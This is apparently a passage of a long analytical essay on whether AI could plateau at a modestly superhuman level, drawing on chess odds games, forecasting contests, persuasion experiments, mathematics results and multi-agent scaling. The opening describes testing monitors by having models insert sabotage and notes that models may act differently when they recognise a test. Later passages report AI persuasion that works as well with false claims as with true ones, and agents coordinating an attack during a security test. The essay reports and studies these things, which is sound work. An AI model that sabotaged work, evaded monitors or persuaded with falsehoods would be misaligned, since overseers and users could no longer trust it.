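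Focusing on monitorability partly avoids this problem, because it replaces a general comparison of minds with something developers can test. For example, they could instruct a model to slip a hundred acts of sabotage into its work and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 99 from one model and only 60 from its successor, developers would have a reason to stop at the first, whatever the models' IQs. The test would be less informative if a model recognised it and behaved differently, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them.

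### Rivals who go ahead

Each developer might prefer a world in which everyone respects the limit to one in which nobody does, and still want to break it. A company that secretly went further could sell a better product or build the next model sooner. Suppose it would gain *G* by doing so, and would pay a penalty *L* if inspectors caught it, which happens with probability *q*. Its expected gain from cheating is

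G − qL

so the penalty deters it only if *qL* is greater than *G*. If the breach is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch one breach in five, the penalty has to be more than $50 billion. OpenAI's proposal includes neither inspectors nor a penalty, so at present the main cost of cheating would be to a company's reputation.

Altman and Brockman are aware of the incentive. They say that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Shared standards are supposed to spare cautious companies this disadvantage.

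Inspection would be harder than it is for nuclear sites. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but a researcher who finds a better training method may lower a model's perplexity without using more chips, and nobody outside the company would notice. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the companies. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could in principle also check perplexity scores.

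Rival companies may also need a government's permission to make such an agreement, because competition law often restricts agreements to hold back products. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between laboratories are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman hopes to use the accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month. He said the companies agreed in it to establish safety standards and best practices.

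But President Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Those reactions came before OpenAI's proposal and were about how fast AI advances rather than how smart it eventually becomes. A permanent limit would be harder for both governments to keep than a temporary slowdown, because they would always be tempted to break it.

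Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also raises the question of whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would accept a cap. If one of them published a model just below the limit, other people could train it further on their own computers, and the copies already made could not be recalled under any later agreement.

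## What extra skill buys in games, forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

A limit on how smart AI becomes would matter little if skill beyond the human level achieved little. AI has already equalled or passed the best people on some measures in chess and Go, forecasting, persuasion and mathematics, so we can check what the extra skill has achieved.

### Chess on equal terms

In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote for CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power had grown by about 60% a year and chess algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate.

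Felten found it very plausible that designing better machines would show the same falling returns. Suppose that a machine's intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* ln *I*

Then *I* grows roughly as *t* ln *t*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and would not be an explosion. Between *t* = 10 and *t* = 100, *t* ln *t* rises about 20-fold, while a straight line through zero rises tenfold.

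The chess record supports this only if Elo points, rather than the odds of winning, are the right measure of output. At 60% growth a year, computing power doubles about every 18 months. If ratings rise by 50 points a year, as AI Impacts found, each doubling comes with about 75 more points. A program with that lead would score 61% against its predecessor, which is odds of about 1.5 to 1. Measured in odds, output therefore grew about 1.5 times with each doubling of computing power, and better algorithms contributed some of that growth. Returns still fell, but much less steeply than the straight-line rise in ratings suggests.

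Chess engines have almost no room left to improve their scores against people. Based on its rating, the best engine of July 2020 would score 98% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, so a later engine could gain at most two more points per hundred games.

Top chess engines draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from deliberately lopsided openings. The draws probably occur because chess is a draw with best play, as draughts is, and because top engines rarely make a losing mistake. An engine that wins five games in a hundred and draws the rest scores 52.5%, a lead of only 17 Elo points, however much better it evaluates positions.

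Go normally has no draws, because White receives a bonus that includes half a point. Its players have long used handicaps. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then one of the world's strongest players, two extra stones and still won. But a program that is very strong on average can still have weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered.

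### Chess with pieces missing

A handicap can measure how large a disadvantage in resources extra skill can overcome. In Second Thoughts, Newman wrote that a chess engine starting without its queen could not beat the human champion. He compared the engines' advantage over champions to an assault rifle's advantage over a musket, which is large but leaves the weaker side some chance.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer-developed engine, now has versions built for such handicaps. In the table, each player gets about one minute in a bullet game, about three in a blitz game, and 90 in a classical game, usually with a little extra time per move.

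| Leela starts without | Pace | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Won 44.5–14.5 |
| A rook | Classical | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | Won 22–9 |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
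| A queen | Bullet | Hikaru Nakamura | Drawn |

Nakamura is one of the best fast chess players in the world, but the rook helped him less than he expected, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Larry Kaufman, who wrote it, is a grandmaster and helps run the handicap versions of Leela.

Newman's claim about the queen still holds, but by a smaller margin than most chess players would have guessed. Even in bullet chess, where the person has almost no time to think, Leela only drew the match. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) estimates that breaking even at blitz against Leela without its queen takes nearly the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, so a champion should win easily.

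With a smaller handicap, people have to play very accurately to win. In Jerusalem, no one who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by a standard engine, and some lost with 90% or more. Leela played up to 12 blitz games at once on a single graphics processor. It keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake, which is a different skill from finding the objectively best move.

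How long the human has to think matters about as much as which piece the engine gives up. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that, without a rook, its engine performed like a player rated 2909 in fast blitz games but only 2321 in slower classical games, a difference of nearly 600 points. It estimates that a classical match would be even against a human rated about 2600 if the engine gives up a knight, or about 2400 if it gives up a rook.

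Xiong's victory also shows the effect of thinking time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight game. After masters and a grandmaster lost heavily on the first day, the organisers allowed an extra second per move. Leela's performance then fell by more than 100 points, though the players had also had more practice by then. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won.

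The lead in these games is still growing. The Leela Chess Zero project reports flat progress in the neural network used at rook odds but rapid progress in how the program searches, and expects faster improvement than ordinary chess allows. However, a person with enough extra material and time can still beat a far stronger player.

### Forecasting

Most forecasting contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, adjusts the average score *B* for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index:

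index = 100 × (1 − √*B*)

On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

In April 2026 the best AI's errors were still about 50% larger than superforecasters' on questions taken from prediction markets, with a Brier score of 0.059 against 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench as a whole, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

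Forecasters in this test see the market's price before they answer, so they can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score they would get that way. The table shows the Brier score calculated from each index in the August 2026 market-question results.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score | Share of an uninformed guesser's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
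| Uninformed guess | 50 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Copying the market price | 70.9 | 0.085 | 66% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 | 76% |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 | 78% |
| Perfect forecaster | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus examined, 442 did significantly worse than copying the market price. None demonstrably beat the price once he allowed for the number of entries, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. They could have gained most of their advantage over a guesser by copying the price.

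The human scores are also old, because the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with people who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the pool of questions had become harder.

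Nobody could reach 100 in practice. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who knows that chance exactly still has an expected Brier score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

The remaining error in the table therefore includes both avoidable mistakes and irreducible error. Nobody knows the proportions, so the best achievable index might be 80 or 95.

Live contests avoid the problem of old human scores. They also avoid using questions whose answers are already known, a weakness that *AI forecasting in 2026* finds in several earlier claims of AI superiority. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly matches ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. Zero means the teams are level, and a negative score means the humans are ahead. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two of 2025. Metaculus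 reports that they scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) gives a summer score of −0.26.

Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie, but individual bots were catching up. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, only four did. Robert de Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he now thinks AI is close to the best human forecasters, which he didn't think when he wrote about it a year earlier. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots.

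On 5 September 2026 an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest for people and machines. Bots also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants may not be the world's best, and the contest covers only four months.

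More skilled forecasters can predict events further ahead. In research that Hindustan Times cites, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI has so far lowered the price of forecasts more than it has improved their accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

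A small edge can also make money if someone bets on it repeatedly. FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it probably involved a good deal of luck as well as skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would gain no meaningful lead over people in geopolitical forecasting. Parity is consistent with that prediction, but AI has only just caught up and could still pull ahead. It also doesn't yet match people on every kind of question. Policymakers most need answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these.

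### Persuasion

AI's lead over experts is clearer in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

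| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

AI beat 56 expert debaters by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI's lead over them was a little larger than their own 3.6-point lead over random laypeople, which roughly fits the description "moderately superhuman".

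The lead came mainly from speed and volume. AI answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

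In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the comparison group's, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

These results count against the view that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about getting people to act against their own interests, and giving part of a £1 windfall to a children's charity is a weak test of that.

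Most of the effect faded with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later for most of the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants had a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A campaign with AI persuaders would probably have to keep talking to people, who may not want to listen outside a paid experiment. The experiments also don't establish whether newer models persuade better than older ones.

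### Mathematics

In mathematics, no opponent can hold a draw and bad luck can't spoil a good answer. Even so, AI scores on the best-known difficult test, Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, approached the maximum in little more than a year. The tier contains research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and used 43 problems for the later Tier 4 test.

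Unsolved problems are a harder test. Also in September 2026, AI on a fixed budget solved only 2 of 68 open problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that a month later OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems, with an average budget of about three hours of computing per problem. Many of the solutions came with formal proofs that a computer can verify, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

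The lists of problems, models and budgets all differed, so the rise from 3% to 18% is not a trend. It does show how much results on open problems depend on the choice of problems and the amount of computing used. An open problem is also not necessarily hard. Some have resisted great mathematicians for decades, but others have had only a few people work on them for a week or two. A better record of past attempts would make AI's successes easier to judge.

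The hundreds of unsolved problems on the list matter as much as the 90 solved ones for judging whether superintelligence could stop at a modest level above humans. They might be only slightly harder, in which case the next model or a larger budget will be enough to solve many of them. Or they might need ideas that current methods don't produce. We can't tell which from a single release of solutions.

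### Telling a plateau from a finished test

A score can stop rising because the test has no harder problems left, because the task itself leaves no room for better results, or because AI has stopped improving. FrontierMath Tier 4 stopped being a useful measure of progress while mathematics still had plenty of unsolved problems. Chess from the normal starting position may leave engines little room for better results, since a perfect player can only draw against another one. Removing a rook gives engines room to improve again, which suggests that their ability was still growing even when their games kept ending in draws.

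Room for improvement runs out in closed tasks, which have fixed rules and a best possible result. Newman suspected in Second Thoughts that AI's lead over humans shrinks as tasks become more open and complex. The lead is huge in chess, moderate in persuasion and close to nothing in forecasting, but it may be small in forecasting only because it is new. AI passed the best chess players about 20 years ago and caught up with the best forecasters only in 2026, and chess engines also had almost no lead when they first drew level with champions. Mathematics fits Newman's pattern badly, because AI went from solving a few percent of hard closed problems to solving open ones in about 15 months.

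To find a real plateau, researchers would need a task where they know that better performance is possible. For example, they could build a simulated world where they know the exact probability of each event, and so can calculate the best achievable Brier score. If several generations of models, each with far more computing power than the last, all fell short of that score by the same amount, the limit would lie in the models rather than in the events.

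Mathematicians could run a similar test by fixing a list of open problems in advance. If people kept solving problems from the list for several years while new models with larger budgets solved none, AI would have stopped below a level that people can reach. For persuasion, researchers could repeat the experiment in which AI had to write at human length and speed. If newer models kept tying with the debaters, AI's remaining advantage would be how much it can write, and better models would add little to that advantage.

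No published result yet meets that standard. The Metaculus contests come closest, with bots and professionals near parity for two seasons in a row, but two seasons are too few. If the bots stayed level with the professionals for several years while the models behind them kept improving, either forecasting would have little room left for improvement or AI would have stopped getting better at it. It would also matter whether the professionals had used AI themselves, because the bots would then be tying with people who already had AI's help.

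## Whether many copies together can solve what one cannot

A million copies of a model can do far more work in a day than one copy. It is less clear whether they can solve a problem that a single copy would never solve, no matter how long it worked.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that extra agents mostly add speed. He thinks that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly as the group grows and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide such problems among them. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much this matters while the models keep improving so steadily. It would matter a great deal in a bounded scenario, where the models had stopped improving.

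### From ten agents to a billion

Even the gain in speed has a limit, because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speed-up from *n* agents when a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

Kimi, a Chinese AI service, claims that a swarm of up to 100 agents finishes work 4.5 times as fast as doing the same work in sequence. If that speedup took all 100 agents, about 21% of the work was sequential, and a million agents would be only 4.7 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore includes a separate limit on parallel work in its model of self-improvement, and assumes that better technology can raise that limit.

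Naam is mainly concerned with harder problems rather than speed. He compares the results of real teams of agents with what forecasters assume about AI research. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last one did.

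One of his charts extends the curves to a billion agents, with each curve's gain from one agent to ten set as one unit. The table uses the same unit for several kinds of returns. In all but the last row, output grows as *n*^α.

| Returns to more agents | Increase in agents that doubles output | Gain from one agent to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' assumption (α ≈ 1.38) | 1.7 times | About 110 billion units |
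| Proportional (α = 1) | 2 times | 111 million units |
| α = 0.5 | 4 times | 14,600 units |
| α = 0.2 | 32 times | 106 units |
| α = 0.1 | 1,024 times | 27 units |
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting point | 9 units |

With logarithmic returns, going from ten agents to a billion adds only eight times as much as going from one to ten.

This comparison depends on the choice of scale, as comparisons of chess programs do. The forecasters model how much research gets done, while tests of AI teams usually measure the share of problems solved, which has to flatten as it nears 100%. The extrapolation is also very long, since a billion agents is ten million times the 100 in Naam's other chart. Naam would like more data, and he treats figures that Anthropic recently released as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

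### Trying again and again

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any answer that turns out to be right. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If one copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies will solve it. A million copies have the same 63% chance on a problem that one copy solves once in a million tries, but only a 0.1% chance if one copy solves it once in a billion.

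A model's average score doesn't show how much extra copies will help. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems in a test on its first try. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 copies trying each problem once will solve about 63% of them. If it instead has a 10% chance on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest, 100 copies will solve nearly all of that tenth, but adding more copies will never raise the score above 10%.

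Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues let models try coding and mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. On real software bugs, one open model fixed 15.9% on the first try and 56% within 250 tries, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in a single try. In many of the tests, each tenfold increase in tries raised the share of problems solved by roughly the same amount.

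We would expect this pattern if the problems differ enormously in difficulty. If a tenth of them take about ten tries, another tenth about a hundred, and so on, then every tenfold increase in tries solves another tenth of the problems. Logarithmic returns like those Naam describes can therefore arise even when the agents never interfere with one another.

Repeated tries also help only if someone can recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues could automatically test computer code and check formal proofs. When they had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the gains levelled off after a few hundred tries. If 1% of copies find the right answer and 30% make the same mistake, the mistake will beat the right answer in almost any large vote.

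### Shared mistakes

Because copies share faults, averaging their answers helps less than it would with independent thinkers. Suppose a firm asks a thousand copies to estimate the cost of a bridge and takes the average. Random slips cancel out, but if every copy underestimates the price of steel, the average will be too low as well. If each copy's error has variance σ², and any two copies' errors have correlation ρ, the average has variance

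σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Independent copies would give σ²/*n*, so the effective number of copies is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As the group grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | A million copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

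The formula applies to averaging, not to a search where one success is enough. If a million copies estimate the cost of a bridge and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates. But the same copies may still find a proof that only a handful of them come across.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that guessed at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These figures suggest that adding a second company's model removes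 only some of the shared errors, though they can't be used directly in the formula because an agreement rate is not the same as ρ.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the effective size of a team from a small trial. The Ringelmann effect is the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them pull together. One of the method's two parameters, β, is positive if more agents still help by adding independent evidence, and close to zero if the team has reached a hard ceiling, as happens in the table when the correlation stays fixed.

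A developer can try to raise that ceiling by making the copies less alike. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), researchers had agents vote on answers. When the agents used the same model and instructions, adding more soon made almost no difference. Teams of more varied agents kept improving as they grew. The researchers conclude that performance depends on the number of non-redundant sources of information in a team rather than the number of agents.

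Shared mistakes also make copies worse at checking one another. Suppose a copy makes a mistake in 10% of its steps. If a second copy catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, only 1% of the steps will remain wrong. But if the second copy overlooks half of the mistakes because it would have made them itself, and catches nine out of ten of the rest, 5.5% will remain wrong. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean's checks don't depend on the model's judgment, which is one reason mathematics suits large groups of agents so well.

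### Sharing results

Scientists have made progress by specialising, checking one another's work and building on earlier results, rather than all trying the same problem from the beginning. Suppose, for example, that a proof has ten steps, and each try at a step has a 10% chance of success. An agent that has to get all ten right in a row succeeds once in ten billion tries. If the agents can check each step and save it for the others, they need about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

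A single agent that saved its checked steps would also need only about a hundred tries, so the huge gain in this example comes from checking and recording, not from the number of agents. A group would only finish sooner. On a long enough problem, however, it is hard to tell speed from ability. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had proved part of a problem about Yang-Mills theory, a set of equations in particle physics. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s. Ten copies of Balaban would have been no smarter than the original, but if Witten is right, they would have finished the work about three decades earlier.

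Agents that share their work can also do better than the same number working alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without fixed roles communicated through a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team of communicating agents did as well as four times as many independent ones, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. But the largest team, with 33 agents, solved only 8.0% of the tasks.

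Park and colleagues also asked teams of four agents to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. The team's program was 1,957 bytes and 99.4% accurate. The best known human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best program from four independent agents was 3,160. In a packing puzzle, another team of four scored 0.922, against 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and a previous record of 0.894. Both tasks gave the agents a clear score to improve. Without a clear measure of progress, or with little computing power, independent agents sometimes did better than teams.

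Other experiments are less encouraging. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports tests of 260 configurations on six benchmarks with standardised tools, instructions and computing power. Coordination helped less once a single agent was already good at a task, and it appeared to create extra work in tasks that needed many tools. Teams without a central checker were more likely to spread errors.

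In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance improved as teams grew to a certain size, then declined. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, fell by 27.45% with eight agents instead of one. Token use also grew with the square of the team's size, so ten times as many agents would use a hundred times as many tokens. This happens when every agent reads everything the others write, which a very large team would have to avoid.

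The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. A 2024 model had no training like this, so its failures are poor evidence about later models. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other during a security test, and hundreds of them organised themselves to attack the company Hugging Face. This shows that copies can coordinate at scale.

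But good coordination doesn't guarantee good judgment. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) criticises the argument that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent just as groups of people can solve problems that no individual can.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most famous case of agents working together is OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that agents had shown that the solutions can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time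 under a suitable smooth force.

OpenAI gave different versions of the Navier-Stokes problem to separate groups of agents, so that some looked for a proof that solutions stay smooth and others for a disproof. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them this result. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof.

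The agents working on Navier-Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens. At Denain and colleagues' estimate of human thinking speed, the same output would take one person more than 2,000 years of work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

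The agents also had help from people. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this role to that of "a bumble bee". The approach came largely from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine explains that they had combined infinitely many well-behaved layers to build solutions that break down. The force acting on their fluid was not smooth, however, and the remaining task was to make it smooth.

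The achievement is evidence that a large group of agents can finish a very hard piece of mathematics, but only weak evidence that the group had to be large. As Naam points out, we can't tell from the number of agents what the additional ones contributed. OpenAI reported no run in which one agent, or a hundred, worked on the same problem with the same model. The model was also new and, by OpenAI's account, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company replaced it with a further-trained version during the run.

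GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof in Lean. Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the statement it proves is the intended one. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

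The result is therefore probably correct, but mathematicians have had trouble learning from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". If other researchers can't use the proof's ideas, it adds less to shared knowledge than its fame suggests, though other agents may be able to use it more easily.

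In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that nobody outside the teams had yet reported confirming that the formal statements matched the original problems, and that part of the Navier-Stokes proof depended on a numerical certificate the two mathematicians had not released.

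Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered Claude towards a version of the problem he understood, after which Claude supplied key steps. If the proof holds up, it will be strong evidence of what one mathematician and a capable model can do together. It can't show how much extra copies contribute, because Alpöge didn't vary their number.

### An experiment that would decide it

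Researchers could test whether many copies can solve what one cannot by giving the same unsolved problems to groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of one model. They would choose the problems in advance and agree on a formal statement of each, so that Lean could check any proof. They would also have to keep the same model throughout and stop people from carrying ideas between groups.

The researchers would need to compare each team with the same number of agents working independently, to measure the value of communication. They would also need to compare it with a single agent given the same total number of tokens, good notes and as much time as it needed. If the single agent eventually solved the same problems, the extra copies would have added only speed. If the team kept solving problems that neither the single agent nor the independent agents could, the extra copies and their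 communication would have added problem-solving ability.

The single-agent comparison would be practical only for small teams. One agent would need about 37 days to match ten agents working for 88 hours, and about 100 years to match 10,000. A group of 10,000 could therefore solve problems that no single copy would solve in a human lifetime, even if the group added only speed.

METR (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of results against resources, and warns that such curves are harder to measure when progress comes in jumps. An unsolved problem is an extreme case, because agents may work on it for days without visible progress and then solve it all at once. The researchers would therefore need many problems, perhaps several hundred. If each cost as much as Navier-Stokes, the largest runs alone could cost more than $1 billion. They could start with smaller teams and easier open problems,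 but if the curve stopped at 100 agents, they would still have to extrapolate a long way, which also weakens Naam's case.

Adding one copy of a newer model to the experiment would show how many copies of the older model it takes to match a better one. If a hundred copies could do so on most problems, a limit on the capability of each model would do little to hold back a developer with plenty of chips. Buying more chips would be a much harder way around the limit if even 10,000 copies fell short.

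## Whether AI-led research can carry AI past a modest level

If many copies of a modestly superhuman system can work together productively, developers will have them do AI research, and the copies might build a system that is more than modestly superhuman. Even if far more capable systems are possible, progress could slow or stall long before reaching them if each improvement takes more effort than the last.

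### An equation for self-improvement

Many models of recursive self-improvement come down to one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

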